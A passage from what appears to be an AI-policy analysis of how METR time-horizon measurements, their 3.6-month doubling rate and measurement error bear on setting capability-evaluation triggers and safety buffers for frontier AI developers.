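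That conclusion is a little too strong. OpenAI's figures come from ordinary work, in which people may give vague instructions or stop an agent early, so they are closer to a lower bound on ability. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, which makes them easier than most real work. A model's ability when a determined user pushes it hard is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

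For a screen, an overestimate mostly causes false alarms. The greater risk is that a single horizon, which averages across tasks, hides which parts of research agents are already good enough to take over. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Tasks that need judgement are harder still. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so progress in coding may not carry over to these tasks. Relaxing on this basis would be risky, because cheap tests with checkable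 answers would not detect an improvement in judgement.

### What a 3.6-month doubling means for the safety buffer

Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months, which is about 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six and 10 in a year.

If a developer sets its capability threshold at a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, the trigger has to be low enough to allow for growth before the next test and for measurement error, which METR says is often a factor of two in either direction.

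| Time between tests | Growth | Trigger with exact measurement | Trigger allowing for a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 33 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 13 hours | 6 hours |

With tests every six months, the trigger must be below a sixth of the threshold. Six months was the longest gap under Anthropic's old policy, and it is still the usual interval at which signatories of the EU Code must reassess their most capable models. The best public models, at 27 hours, are above every trigger in the table except the 33 hours for monthly tests with exact measurement. Real measurements aren't exact, and at the current pace these models would reach 40 hours in about two months, so their developers would have to run the full evaluation now.

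The growth part of the buffer is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The estimated doubling times changed by less than 10%, which puts six-month growth between about 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Horizons are therefore better for measuring how much a model has improved than for determining whether it has reached 40 hours.

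Time horizons also grow at different rates in different fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times from about 3 months on competition mathematics to about 20 months on Tesla's self-driving software. Over six months, horizons would grow fourfold at the faster rate and by about 23% at the slower one. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were roughly 50 times shorter than in other fields, perhaps partly because models clicked in the wrong place. A better clicking tool could suddenly remove such an obstacle, and no buffer based on past growth would allow for that.

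Progress inside a company may be faster than the public trend. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. If 5 index points still matched one doubling, Anthropic's trend of 29 points a year would double horizons about every two months and increase them more than sevenfold in six months. The conversion may no longer hold, and Anthropic's index may not use quite the same scale as Epoch's. Still, a developer should base its buffer on its internal models when they are improving faster than public ones.

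The full evaluation takes time as well. Horizons can grow by up to about 10% during the one to two weeks METR needs for a time-horizon test, by 47% during a two-month study, and about tenfold during a year-long one. The screen therefore has to trigger a slow study much earlier than a quick one. For example, a developer whose best model has a two-hour horizon would reach the six-hour trigger in about six months if it kept up with the public trend. If its full evaluation takes a year to build, the developer should already have started building it.
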